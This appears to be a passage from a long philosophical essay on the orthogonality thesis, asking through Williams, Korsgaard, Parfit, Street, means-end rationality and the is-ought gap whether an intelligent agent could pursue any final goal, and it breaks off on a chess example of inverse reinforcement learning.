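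He also counted things like loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects among a person's motivations, along with desires. So he wasn't an instrumentalist. He thought people can reason their way out of a final goal or into a new one, but which goals they can reach this way depends on the motivations they start with.

His main example of an external reason comes from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he should join the army too. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. If his family still says that there is a reason for him to enlist, they must mean an external one. Williams argued against such reasons roughly as follows:

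1. If there is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain his enlisting. So he would have to come to believe that he had the reason, and acquire a new motivation in doing so.
3. He would have to reach this belief by deliberating correctly. It wouldn't count if his family's rhetoric simply carried him away.
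4. But he has no motivation from which correct deliberation could lead to the new one. If he had, the reason would have been internal all along.

Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are very probably all false. He thought it may be sensible to call people cruel, selfish or imprudent, but that we are bluffing if we call them irrational when nothing in their motivations supports the charge. On this view, a sand-counter that ignored suffering might be callous but would not be irrational.

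Williams accepted the uncomfortable consequence that a sick man has no internal reason to take the medicine he needs if he truly has no interest in his health and neither a false belief nor poor deliberation explains this. Williams added that we rarely believe anyone is like this. When we tell a man who seems indifferent to his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

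### Korsgaard on what reason requires

Premise 4 presupposes that correct deliberation must start from a motivation. Christine Korsgaard challenged this in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She argued that doubt about whether reason can motivate us always depends on doubt about what reason requires of us.

A consideration's failure to move someone doesn't prove that it isn't a reason. Suppose someone claims that reason requires everyone to help people in need, and a passer-by is unmoved. The claim may be false, or the passer-by may be irrational. Rage, grief and depression can stop people from responding even to obvious reasons, such as the fact that they must ring the dentist today if they want their toothache treated this week. A reason only has to be able to move people insofar as they are rational, and we can't tell what would move a fully rational person until we know what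 rationality requires.

Korsgaard's objection succeeds against anyone who tries to derive instrumentalism from the Humean theory alone, but it doesn't show that reason requires anything of our final goals. Williams thought the burden of proof lay with people who say it does, and Korsgaard's paper doesn't meet that burden. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* raises a related worry, that Williams's view might fail on its own terms because it relies on the idea of a rationally sound route.

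Philosophers disagree about the conditions under which someone's desires would reveal her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposals. She might need full information, a vivid awareness of all the relevant facts, or faultless deliberation from her existing motivations, as Williams held. Korsgaard required her to be practically rational, and McDowell required her to be ideally virtuous. An agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand could have full information and deliberate faultlessly, but it couldn't be ideally virtuous. More demanding conditions rule out more goals, but they also have less to do with skill at prediction and planning.

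### Future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tried to show that some desires are irrational with the example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit stipulated that the man isn't mistaken about anything. He knows that an operation will hurt far more on Tuesday than on Wednesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that the calendar is only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he books the operation for a Tuesday, and all he can say in favour of this choice is that the pain will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thought that this was no reason, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

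Parfit was generally tolerant of odd desires. He thought people could love or hate cold showers without making a mistake, and he admired a whim Nagel had imagined, wanting there to be parsley on the moon. Even wanting the worse of two pains could make sense, as a penance or as a way to toughen oneself. But he objected to drawing an arbitrary line between things that are alike. Another of his characters gives generously to strangers hit by a flood within a mile of his home, but nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit called this pattern irrational, but said that someone who cared about nobody else might be deplorable without being irrational.

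In a magazine interview, Parfit (1995) compared indifference to future Tuesdays with many people's tendency to postpone an ordeal even when they know it will be worse later. He claimed that the fact that it will be worse is a reason not to postpone it, and that the fact that it will be further away is no reason to postpone it. The comparison makes the Tuesday case seem less fanciful, but it also suggests that people of ordinary intelligence can be irrational in this way.

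Parfit's objection to arbitrary lines might even apply to the sand-counter, which cares about every grain on Boracay and none on the next island. But the sand-counter could avoid the objection by counting all the sand in the world. To criticise that goal, Parfit would need his further claim that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. Instrumentalists reject this claim, and the Tuesday case gives it little support, since the man seems irrational because he treats similar pains differently.

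### Street's reply

Sharon Street answered Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thought the man seems irrational mainly because Parfit says so little about him, and she gave two fuller accounts of his psychology. The philosopher Richard Chappell describes both in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

In the version closest to Parfit's text, the man's attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he is content to have an agonising operation booked for the next day, but on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. If he foresees this on Monday, he may arrange things so that he can't escape. He seems more like two people in conflict, one of whom controls the body on Tuesdays, than like one person with an irrational goal.

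In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is still indifferent to the pain when Tuesday comes. Perhaps a strange evolutionary history has left him detached from the pain he feels on Tuesdays, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. This is less far-fetched than it sounds. *Passé Pains* discusses people who seem unbothered by some of their pains and who, many of us feel, aren't harmed by them. If Indy's pain won't bother him on Tuesday, it is sensible for him to have the operation then.

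Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. To test this, he imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy has to choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when the machine will make him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. Indy no longer seems reasonable if he chooses Tuesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering in the normal way and was never an example of the attitude Parfit described.

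This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Parfit's man. But Street could accept that a stranger version of Indy would choose Tuesday and still deny that he is irrational. She thinks a person's reasons for action depend on their own evaluative point of view, and by assumption nothing in this man's point of view counts against the choice. Chappell still finds the choice intuitively irrational. The two sides then describe the man in the same way and disagree only about whether to criticise him.

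### The agony argument

Parfit gave another case in *On What Matters* (2011), one that doesn't depend on days of the week. Someone knows that a future event will put him in agony. He has thought about it carefully and has no desire now to avoid the agony. Nor would the agony frustrate any of his other aims.

Parfit's target was the Humean claim about reasons, which he called subjectivism. According to subjectivists, facts about our desires provide all our reasons. Usually they have in mind desires for things we want for their own sake, which Parfit called "telic" desires, as Wessels, in *Vermeiden von Schmerzen* ("Avoiding Pain"), explains. Edward sets out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

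1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivism implies that he has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

Subjectivists can reject premise 2. Part of what makes an experience agony is that the person hates it while it lasts. A theory that counts his future desires as well as his present ones would therefore give him a reason to avoid it. The argument works only against subjectivists who think that reasons come from present desires alone.

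Those subjectivists can reject premise 1, as Williams would presumably have done. He accepted that a man with no interest in his health has no reason to take his medicine, and he could likewise say that a man with no desire to avoid agony has no reason to avoid it. He could add that we find this so hard to believe because every real person we have met wants to avoid agony. But most people are surer that agony gives us a reason to avoid it than of any theory of reasons, so the argument does count against this form of subjectivism.

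The argument is about reasons, so Parfit needed another premise to reach a conclusion about rationality. He held that once we know the relevant facts, what it is rational to want is what we have most reason to want. The man knows about the agony, so if he has a decisive reason to avoid it, his indifference is irrational. Even then, the argument shows only that one's own future agony matters. It would not apply to a sand-counter that couldn't feel pain, which would have no future agony to be indifferent to.

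### An ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent" Caligula, who resembles the cruel Roman emperor but has no mistaken beliefs or conflicting values. This Caligula wants other people to suffer, and would still want this however long he reflected.

Caligula is a problem for anyone who thinks consistency is enough to make a person moral. Korsgaard thinks certain moral judgements are true from every possible point of view, so even Caligula must be overlooking something his own commitments bind him to. Street, by contrast, accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible and would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

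Many philosophers reject her view because of this implication. But saying that Caligula has conclusive reason to do it, in her sense, only describes what follows from his values and doesn't excuse him. Everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him. Williams's criticisms seem to fit Caligula better than the charge of irrationality does, since his fault is cruelty rather than confusion.

### Coherence and convergence

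One can criticise a set of final goals as incoherent without claiming that any single goal is irrational. Suppose a man prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo and Oslo to Rome. Each preference is unobjectionable, but together they prevent him from choosing a holiday, because whichever city he picks, he prefers another. Most philosophers agree that something is wrong with his preferences. However, a requirement of coherence rules out only combinations of desires, so it is easiest to meet for an agent with very few, such as one that wants only to count sand.

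Michael Smith thought that rational desires must be more than consistent. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, explains that Smith built on Williams's account, focusing chiefly on deliberation. Smith thought Williams had overlooked an important way of deliberating, in which we look for more general desires that would explain and justify our particular ones. For example, a man who helps flood victims within a mile of his home might ask himself why he does it. If the answer is that people in trouble need help, that justification applies equally to people further away, and he may start to care about them too. Smith expected fully informed people to arrive at the same desires by deliberating in this way.

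Parfit's altruist shows how this could work, but he starts out caring about other people. Caligula could make his desires more coherent in the same way and become more consistently cruel. Two sets of desires might each be perfectly unified without having anything in common, just as two crosswords can each have a perfect solution without sharing a word. Smith's best evidence for convergence is that argument has helped end moral disagreements that once looked permanent, such as the one about slavery. But the people who changed their minds already had much in common, including an aversion to pain and a need for one another's company, so their agreement is weak evidence about how an agent with neither would respond to argument.

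### Making vague goals precise

People often don't know exactly what their final goals are, though instrumentalists usually write as if they do. Williams's example was someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would make for one. Aurel Kolnai had argued that we deliberate about ends as well as means, and David Wiggins found a similar view in Aristotle. Someone who wants a satisfying career has to work out what that would be for her before she can look for the most efficient means to it. Elijah Millgram describes this as making a goal definite enough for means-end reasoning to begin.

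Suppose someone wants a satisfying career and decides that it would be one in medicine. A medical career is then what her goal consists in, rather than a means to it in the way that a medical degree is a means to becoming a doctor. She can specify her goal well or badly. If she chose medicine only because the first careers leaflet she picked up was about nursing, we could criticise her thinking without finding any mistake about means.

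Specifying a final goal is the most convincing exception to instrumentalism, because it is ordinary and doesn't depend on any mysterious requirement of reason. It could also change people's aims a great deal, since someone who wants "a good life" might come to specify it in ways that would have shocked her younger self. But the result still has to be a specification of the original goal. The sand-counter may need to decide whether a crumb of coral is a grain of sand, and neither answer will make it care about suffering.

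### Irrational and effective

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if some final goals are irrational, as Parfit thought, a sufficiently intelligent agent couldn't have them. It claims that if the man in Parfit's example were fully rational, he would start to care about his pains equally whatever day they fell on, and that we should expect something similar of an agent millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann.

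But Parfit's example of an irrational preference works only if we can coherently describe a man who has that preference, knows all the facts and acts on it successfully. He might be an excellent planner who compares surgeons and schedules every painful procedure for a Tuesday. Bostrom cites the example to show that an agent could be irrational in Parfit's sense without being any less intelligent in Bostrom's.

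Some irrationality does make agents less effective. If the man's attitude changes at midnight, he will spend his Mondays making plans and his Tuesdays trying to wreck them. Someone with circular preferences might keep paying to exchange one holiday for another until he runs out of money. An intelligent agent that noticed problems like these would have an instrumental reason to remove them, whatever it wanted. But the man could remove his by becoming indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays too, which would make him more effective without making his goal any more reasonable. Caligula doesn't have these problems. If he is irrational, his irrationality doesn't interfere with anything he cares about, so getting better at achieving his goals would give him no reason to change them.

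## Why should an agent take the means to its ends?

John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live. The man knows he can escape only through an open window, but he sits on the windowsill and sings until the flames reach him. Instrumentalists say his final goals can't be irrational, but most would still call him irrational. They think that to act rationally, people need only take the means to their ends.

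This requirement is awkward for anyone who also thinks that every reason for action depends on a desire. Such a person can say that the man ought to use the window because he wants to live. But it is harder to say which desire makes it true that he ought to do what serves his desires. (Hume avoids this difficulty if, as Millgram and others think, he was a sceptic who didn't accept the requirement at all.)

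### An exact statement

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers largely agree that someone violates a requirement if three things are true of her at once:

- She intends an end.
- She believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means.
- She doesn't intend that means.

The means-end requirement applies to intentions because merely wanting something commits a person to very little. Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, gives the example of someone who values world peace but believes it can only be achieved by slaughtering half the world's population. She can give up hope of peace and still value it without being irrational.

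The agent must also believe that the means is necessary. A woman who intends to go to Alaska needn't intend to fly there if she could take a ship. And the agent must believe that she has to intend the means now. A new student who intends to get a doctorate can wait several years before she thinks about the final paperwork. The man on the windowsill has no other way out and can't wait.

### Hampton's comparison with morality

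The means-end requirement seems to apply to people whatever they want, so its authority can't come from any particular desire. A Humean might suggest that everyone has a general desire to take the means to their ends, perhaps because evolution favoured it. Finlay points out that such a desire would be contingent. If the man on the windowsill lacked it, the requirement wouldn't apply to him, and he could sing without being irrational.

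The philosopher Jean Hampton concluded that the means-end requirement has the same kind of authority as a moral command. Many Humeans find it mysterious that people could be bound to help a stranger regardless of what they themselves want. Hampton thought it equally mysterious that people could be bound to take the means to their ends, whatever those ends are. On her view, anyone who accepts the means-end requirement therefore has no principled ground for ruling out the requirement to help.

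This weakens one objection to moral requirements, but it doesn't show that there are any. An instrumentalist can also reply that the man on the windowsill is in conflict with himself, because he intends to live, whereas a passer-by who ignores a stranger in trouble needn't be in conflict with anything she intends.

### Dreier's regress

In a 1997 paper, James Dreier argued that the means-end requirement has a special status that no further desire could give it. He adapted a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles gets a tortoise to accept that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles then gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true, but the tortoise still won't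 accept the conclusion. More premises won't help, because the tortoise doesn't draw conclusions from the premises he has.

The man on the windowsill has a similar problem. Suppose we could give him a new desire, to take the means to his ends. Going through the window would then serve two of his ends, staying alive and taking the means to his ends. But it already served the first, and he stayed where he was. If having an end doesn't move him to take the means to it, giving him more ends won't help.

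This is a convincing argument that moving from ends to means doesn't consist in having a further desire. Humeans about motivation can accept this. They hold that a belief needs a desire to motivate, but they needn't hold that combining the two takes another desire. The planning robot that compared apples with nuts also needed a rule for choosing the action with the highest score, and that rule wasn't one of its goals.

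Dreier argued that nobody can give a practical reason to someone who never moves from ends to means, so accepting the means-end requirement is a condition of responding to reasons at all. He took this to support the view that all reasons are ultimately instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't follow. People who can't read can't follow written instructions, but we can't infer from this what the instructions are. Similarly, someone might need to be able to take means to act on any reason, including a reason to help strangers that doesn't depend on her desires.

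Railton used the same regress to answer a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He argued that she already shows a commitment to means-end reasoning by asking whether complying would serve her ends, and that she can't treat this commitment as just another end she could drop. But she could think of means-end reasoning as an ability and ask why she should use it, since people have no reason to do many of the things they can do.

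### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997, argues that the means-end requirement can't be the only requirement of practical reason. One of her arguments goes roughly as follows:

1. A requirement can guide people only if they could violate it.
2. If a person's ends are simply whatever she pursues, she can't fail to pursue them.
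3. So her ends must be something else, such as what she has reason to want or what she "really wants".
4. In that case, she must be required to pursue those ends rather than the ones she is actually pursuing.
5. This is a requirement about ends, so the means-end requirement is not the only one.

Howard, who refuses the injections that would save his life, shows why the second step matters. If his refusal proves that he wants most to avoid needles, then he has taken effective means to his end. We can say that he has failed to take the means only if we say that his end is a long life, even though he isn't pursuing it. Korsgaard thinks we then need to explain why he should pursue that end rather than the one that moves him.

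She concludes that reason can require people to take the means to their ends only if it also requires them to have certain ends. A principle that passes reasons from ends to means can't give anyone a reason to take the means unless there was already a reason to pursue the end, just as a law that passes a person's debts on to their heirs doesn't create a debt if the person owed nothing.

Even if this is right, the argument leaves open which ends are required. One option in the third step is that people should pursue what they really want, but the sand-counter really wants to count sand, and Caligula really wants other people to suffer. So Korsgaard needs separate arguments to show that reason requires moral ends.

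She also offers an explanation of the requirement's authority. She says that to will an end "is to give oneself a law", and that this law includes taking the necessary means. Someone who wills the end but not the means is therefore breaking her own commitment. This explanation fits the man in the hotel well, but it fits less well when people see nothing good in what they are doing. Suppose a smoker intends to have a cigarette, although she thinks she has no reason to. She would still be irrational if she refused to look for her lighter, knowing she couldn't smoke without it. But it is hard to see how she could have prescribed the cigarette to herself if she saw nothing good in it.

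Korsgaard adds that if a person always let timidity, idleness or depression stop her from taking the means to her ends, she would never really will anything, and so wouldn't exist as an agent. That may well be true, but most people fail only sometimes. Someone who neglects to set her alarm tonight won't stop being an agent, so Korsgaard's argument can't explain why she should set it.

### Hubin's brute facts

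In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) denies that instrumentalists must hold that some ends are required. He thinks it is easy to distinguish what people value from what they pursue. In his example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She pursues harmony because she believes it will eventually lead to a healthy relationship, but only standing up to her mother would work. An instrumentalist can therefore tell Amelia that she should pursue something else, without criticising what she wants.

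Korsgaard would ask why Amelia should do what serves her values. Hubin answers with a comparison from the philosophy of law. A parking rule may be valid because a council made it under powers a statute gave it, and the statute may be valid because a parliament passed it properly. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that this chain ends in a basic rule that people in the society simply accept. This rule is the test of validity for the other rules, and is itself neither valid nor invalid. Hart compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which was the standard for all other measurements in metres, so nobody could sensibly ask whether its own length was correct.

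Hubin thinks that a person's ultimate ends are likewise brute facts about her, neither rational nor irrational in themselves. On his view, an action's being "rationally advisable" for her consists in its having the right relation to those facts. If so, her reason to take the means does not have to come from a reason to have the end.

Hubin also answers Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on radios but seems to have no reason to. Hubin agrees that the man has no reason, but says that being disposed to do something is different from valuing it. For example, some people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, but this gives them no reason to do so.

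Hubin's view is consistent, but it makes the means-end "ought" much weaker than most people take it to be. He accepts that he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their values give them. The man on the windowsill could likewise agree that using the window is rationally advisable in Hubin's sense and still ask whether that settles what to do. Hubin answers that it doesn't, because calling an action rationally advisable evaluates it only from the point of view of the agent's own values.

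### The murderer's means

A different problem is that the requirement seems to endorse terrible actions. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Let E be his intention to stay in power, B his belief about what this takes, and M an intention to kill his rival. We can state the requirement in two ways:

Narrow scope: if E and B, then he is required to have M.

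Wide scope: he is required to make it the case that, if E and B, then M.

The ruler has E and B, so on the narrow-scope version he is required to intend murder. If this means that he ought to intend it, the conclusion is badly wrong, since nobody can make a murder reasonable just by deciding on an end that needs one.

That conclusion doesn't follow on the wide-scope version, which Broome defended. The ruler is required only to avoid having E and B without M. He can do this by giving up his intention to stay in power, as he should. In Finlay's milder example, a man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring, then finds that he can get one only by stealing it. The sensible response is to give her something else.

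The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a harder case for Broome, in which the ruler can't change his intention or his belief. He can then satisfy the wide-scope requirement only by intending the murder. If he ought to satisfy it, and people ought to do whatever is necessary for what they ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder. Broome's defenders can reject the second of these premises. Or they can follow Michael Bratman, who thinks we have a reason to be coherent because we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that this reason disappears when someone can't revise his ends.

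The wide-scope requirement also treats all ways of becoming coherent alike. The ruler could satisfy it by persuading himself, against the evidence, that his rival is harmless. This would be better than murder, but it seems a less rational response than giving up power. So the wide-scope version correctly identifies which combinations of attitudes are incoherent, but it doesn't specify how to resolve them.

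### Is there any reason to be coherent?

Niko Kolodny doubts that people have a reason to satisfy even the wide-scope requirement. A reason to be coherent would have to apply to beliefs and intentions together. But reasons for belief are evidence that something is true, while reasons for intention concern what is worth doing, and it is unclear what single consideration could count as both.

The usual suggestion is that coherent people do better. Kolodny replies that people can become coherent as easily by changing the wrong attitude as the right one, as the ruler would if he decided on the murder. And even if a general tendency towards coherence is useful, it doesn't follow that there is a reason to be coherent in every case.

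He has another explanation of why the requirement seems to have authority. When we tell the man on the windowsill that he is being irrational, we are pointing out that he has, as he sees it, a reason to go through the window. The man feels the force of that reason, which may or may not be a good one, and mistakes it for the force of a rule about coherence.

This works well for the man in the hotel, but less well for another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry by Kolodny and John Brunero. A woman intends to kill her boss, although she knows she ought to give up the plan. She believes she can do it only by poisoning the office coffee, and she comes to intend that. She has gone against her own judgement about her reasons, but she seems to have satisfied some requirement that she was violating before.

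Finlay goes further than Kolodny and denies that there is a means-end requirement. He thinks that a genuine requirement of reason must be one that people can violate and can reasonably be expected to meet, and that no version of the means-end requirement satisfies both conditions. If he is right, the man on the windowsill can't intend to live while refusing to do what he knows it takes. Perhaps he only wishes he could live. But people often say they failed to do what they fully intended, and Finlay has to explain all such cases in other ways.

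### The norm and the capacity

An agent can be good at taking the means to its ends without being required to take them. The planning robot takes the corridor with the highest predicted reward because of how its parts work. It needn't believe that it ought to, and we can explain its success without deciding whether anything requires it to choose well. Dreier's regress suggests that such a belief wouldn't help. If the robot didn't already use its scores to choose actions, it wouldn't act on the belief that it ought to either.

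The norm can also apply to someone whose capacity has failed. The man on the windowsill might fully agree with Broome's account, admit that he is being irrational, and keep singing.

This distinction limits what Korsgaard's argument can show about the sand-counter. Suppose she is right that people are required to take the means to their ends only if some ends are required. Instrumentalism would then be false, because it holds that taking the means is required but that no ends are. Reason would either require certain ends or make no requirements of action at all.

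If reason requires certain ends and counting sand isn't one of them, the sand-counter has a rational defect. If reason requires nothing, the sand-counter isn't required to build its sorting machines. In both cases it could still foresee the tide, raise the money and build them. (Some Kantians claim that being an agent requires having certain ends, but that would threaten the orthogonality thesis only if nothing could plan effectively without being an agent in their sense.) An argument about where requirements get their authority therefore doesn't show that the sand-counter is impossible. That would take an argument that its goal must interfere with its ability to predict and plan.

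## Can values be worked out from facts alone?

The motivating-belief objection assumes that any sufficiently intelligent agent will acquire certain beliefs about what is good. The most straightforward way to acquire them would be deduction. For example, a sand-counter that knew all the ordinary facts about pain might deduce that it ought to relieve pain. If there is an is-ought gap, no such deduction is possible. But this would give the orthogonality thesis only limited support, because agents can learn many things they can't deduce.

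### Hume's paragraph

The idea comes from the last paragraph of Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Hume says that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs. Then, without warning, they switch from what "is" to what "ought" to be. Since "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", he wants them to explain how it can follow from entirely different statements, which seems to him "altogether inconceivable".

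Philosophers disagree about what Hume meant in his paragraph on "is" and "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises, which Hare and others called Hume's Law. Some readers think Hume was also denying that moral judgements state facts. Others think he was ruling out only strict proof, so that evidence could still support a moral conclusion. Radcliffe, in *Hume on the Nature of Morality*, reads the paragraph as advice about how we discover the connection between facts and values, which is by feeling rather than reasoning.

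The boldest readings are hard to reconcile with what Hume says elsewhere. Pigden points out that Hume defines virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and then sets out to discover by observation which qualities do so. If the definition is correct, facts about what spectators approve of settle what is virtuous. Pigden thinks Hume was making a narrower point about logic, against philosophers such as John Locke who hoped to deduce morality from self-evident truths. (Part of his evidence is that Hume calls "is" and "ought" "copulations of propositions", a technical expression from the logic of the time. Everywhere else, according to Pigden, Hume uses "copulation" to mean sex.)

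### Tea and New Zealanders

Even the narrow point about logic seems to have counterexamples. The New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior had defended Hume's Law when he was young, but in 1960 he changed his mind and offered this argument:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The argument is valid because "either A or B" is true whenever A is true. If its conclusion counts as an "ought" statement, Prior has derived an "ought" from a factual premise about tea.

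Suppose we say instead that the conclusion doesn't count as an "ought" statement. Then we can use it as a premise:

1. Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
2. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid. Its conclusion is certainly an "ought" statement, but we have just agreed that neither premise is one. (The second premise is false, but that doesn't matter, because Hume's Law is about which conclusions follow from which premises.) So one of the two arguments seems to break Hume's Law, however we classify the "either-or" statement.

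In *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, Pigden replies that "ought" is vacuous in the conclusion about tea. He calls a word vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if we could replace it with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument would still be valid. From the same premise, we could just as well conclude that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. We could also conclude that either tea-drinking is common or New Zealanders ought *not* to be shot. Pigden then appeals to a theorem of standard logic: apart from logical words such as "not" and "all", a word can appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it also appears in the premises. Prior's argument that New Zealanders ought to be shot is consistent with this theorem, because "ought" already appears in one of its premises.

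On this account, the is-ought gap isn't specific to morality, since premises that don't mention hedgehogs can't imply a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs either. But the theorem applies only if "ought" isn't a logical word. Gerhard Schurz thinks it is, and he proved a different result for a wide range of logics that treat it as one. As Pigden explains, if purely factual premises imply a statement about what someone ought to do, they also imply the same statement with any other action substituted, including the opposite one, so the argument couldn't help anyone decide what to do.

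Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, treat Hume's Law alongside similar claims, such as that nobody can derive a statement about the future from statements about the past and present. Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* improves on that account with a theorem about changes in moral standards. She calls a statement normative if it could go from true to false when the standards change but the ordinary facts don't. She proves that premises that aren't normative never entail a normative conclusion, unless the truth of the premises guarantees that the conclusion would stay true whatever the standards were.

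Prior's "either-or" statement is normative by this definition because, if the English gave up tea, its truth would depend on whether the standards required shooting New Zealanders. But as long as tea-drinking is common, the statement is true on any standards, so deriving it from the fact about tea falls under the exception. When Prior uses it as a premise together with the claim that tea-drinking isn't common, he starts from normative premises, so the theorem allows him to reach a normative conclusion.

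The exception also covers a more serious example that George Mavrodes gave in 1964. Many philosophers think that people can't have a duty to do the impossible. If they are right, the fact that a surgeon can't operate in two hospitals at once implies that she has no duty to.

The exception covers every valid argument from non-normative premises. Changing the standards can't make those premises false, so it can't make a conclusion that follows from them false either. This might seem too generous, but the theorem is still informative, because it implies that facts entail an "ought" only when every possible moral standard agrees on it, given those facts. Not every possible standard agrees that we ought to relieve suffering. A standard could, without contradiction, rank worlds only by how much sand someone has counted in them.

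### Searle's promise

John Searle published a more substantial derivation in 1964. It has five steps:

1. Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle adds conditions where he needs them, for example that Jones wasn't acting in a play and that other things are equal. The first step is only a report of what Jones said, yet the conclusion is that Jones ought to do one thing rather than another. No trick with "either-or" could produce that kind of conclusion.

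The theorems about logic don't settle whether Searle succeeds, because his argument relies on what "promise" means. Similarly, "Fritz has no wife" follows from "Fritz is a bachelor" only because of what "bachelor" means.

Hare gave the standard reply, that Searle has hidden a moral principle in the move from promising to being obliged. "Obligation" can mean what the rules of some practice require. Under the rules of duelling, an insulted gentleman was obliged to fight. A historian can report this without believing that the gentleman ought to have fought. Similarly, Searle may have shown only that the rules of promising require Jones to pay. To conclude that Jones ought to pay, we have to add that people ought to follow those rules.

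Searle's argument still needs a moral premise even if, as a defender could say, anyone who sincerely calls Jones's words a promise has already accepted that they bind him. In that case, "Jones promised" does more than report a fact, so the moral premise is needed earlier, to get from a description of what Jones said to "Jones promised."

### Water and H₂O

Moral realists don't need a derivation like Searle's. Many of them are naturalists, who think that moral facts are natural facts, perhaps about pleasure or about what makes creatures flourish. Naturalists can accept that nobody could deduce "this is good" from a description that uses only natural terms. Water is H₂O, but "water" and "H₂O" don't mean the same thing, and chemists had to discover the composition of water because nobody could have worked it out by thinking about the word. Goodness might likewise be a natural property even if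 "good" can't be defined in natural terms.

Pigden uses this example to separate claims about words from claims about the world. We can't deduce conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, but that doesn't show that hedgehogs are supernatural. Similarly, the fact that we can't deduce moral facts from natural ones doesn't show that moral facts are something extra. Pigden has no stake in defending naturalism, since he thinks that all simple, positive moral judgements are false.

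The comparison with water shows that naturalism is possible, but not how we could find out which version is true. Chemists can find out what water is made of by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen, but two people who disagree about whether goodness is pleasure or flourishing might agree about the result of every experiment.

Naturalism also supports the motivating-belief objection less than one might hope. Suppose goodness is flourishing. A sand-counter that studies animals closely may already know which of them are flourishing, and so know the relevant facts, without being moved at all. An anti-Humean would have to say that it still doesn't know that flourishing is good, and that knowing this would move it.

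### Logic and motivation

If someone found a valid proof, from facts nobody disputes, that everyone ought to relieve suffering, the sand-counter could check every line and accept the conclusion. It would then have a new belief, but Humeans and anti-Humeans would still disagree about whether that belief alone could motivate it to act.

Even if values can't be deduced from facts, the sand-counter might still learn that suffering is bad. Russell's work on similar gaps offers a comparison. Nobody can deduce from the past that the sun will rise tomorrow, but an intelligent agent can clearly still know that it will. Moral knowledge might also come from something other than deduction, such as intuition or finding the best explanation of our experience. If it did, the is-ought gap would give us no reason to think it couldn't motivate. The gap is about which statements follow from which, while Hume's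 claim that reason is inert, as Pigden reads it, is about what causes what in human minds.

Non-cognitivists can argue that the best explanation of the gap between "is" and "ought" is that moral judgements express emotions or prescribe actions. This would also explain why moral judgements motivate, and it would undermine the motivating-belief objection, because there would be no moral beliefs for intelligence to produce. But Pigden explains the gap more simply, by arguing that valid arguments never introduce new subject matter. Nobody thinks that remarks about hedgehogs express emotions just because we can't derive them from remarks about other things. He admits that non-cognitivists would have a better case if Schurz were right and the gap depended on special features of "ought".

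### The chess player who loses

So far the facts have been about the world in general. A more modest project is to infer what one person values from what she does. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to the reward, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose that Vera is playing chess and a pawn is threatening her queen. If she moves the queen, she has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If she leaves it, she has a 10 per cent chance. She leaves it and loses the game. We can score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, or the other way round if she wants to lose. Moving the queen then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for someone who wants to win, and the other scores work in the same way:

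| | Move the queen | Leave the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Vera wants to win | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Vera wants to lose | −0.6 | 0.8 |

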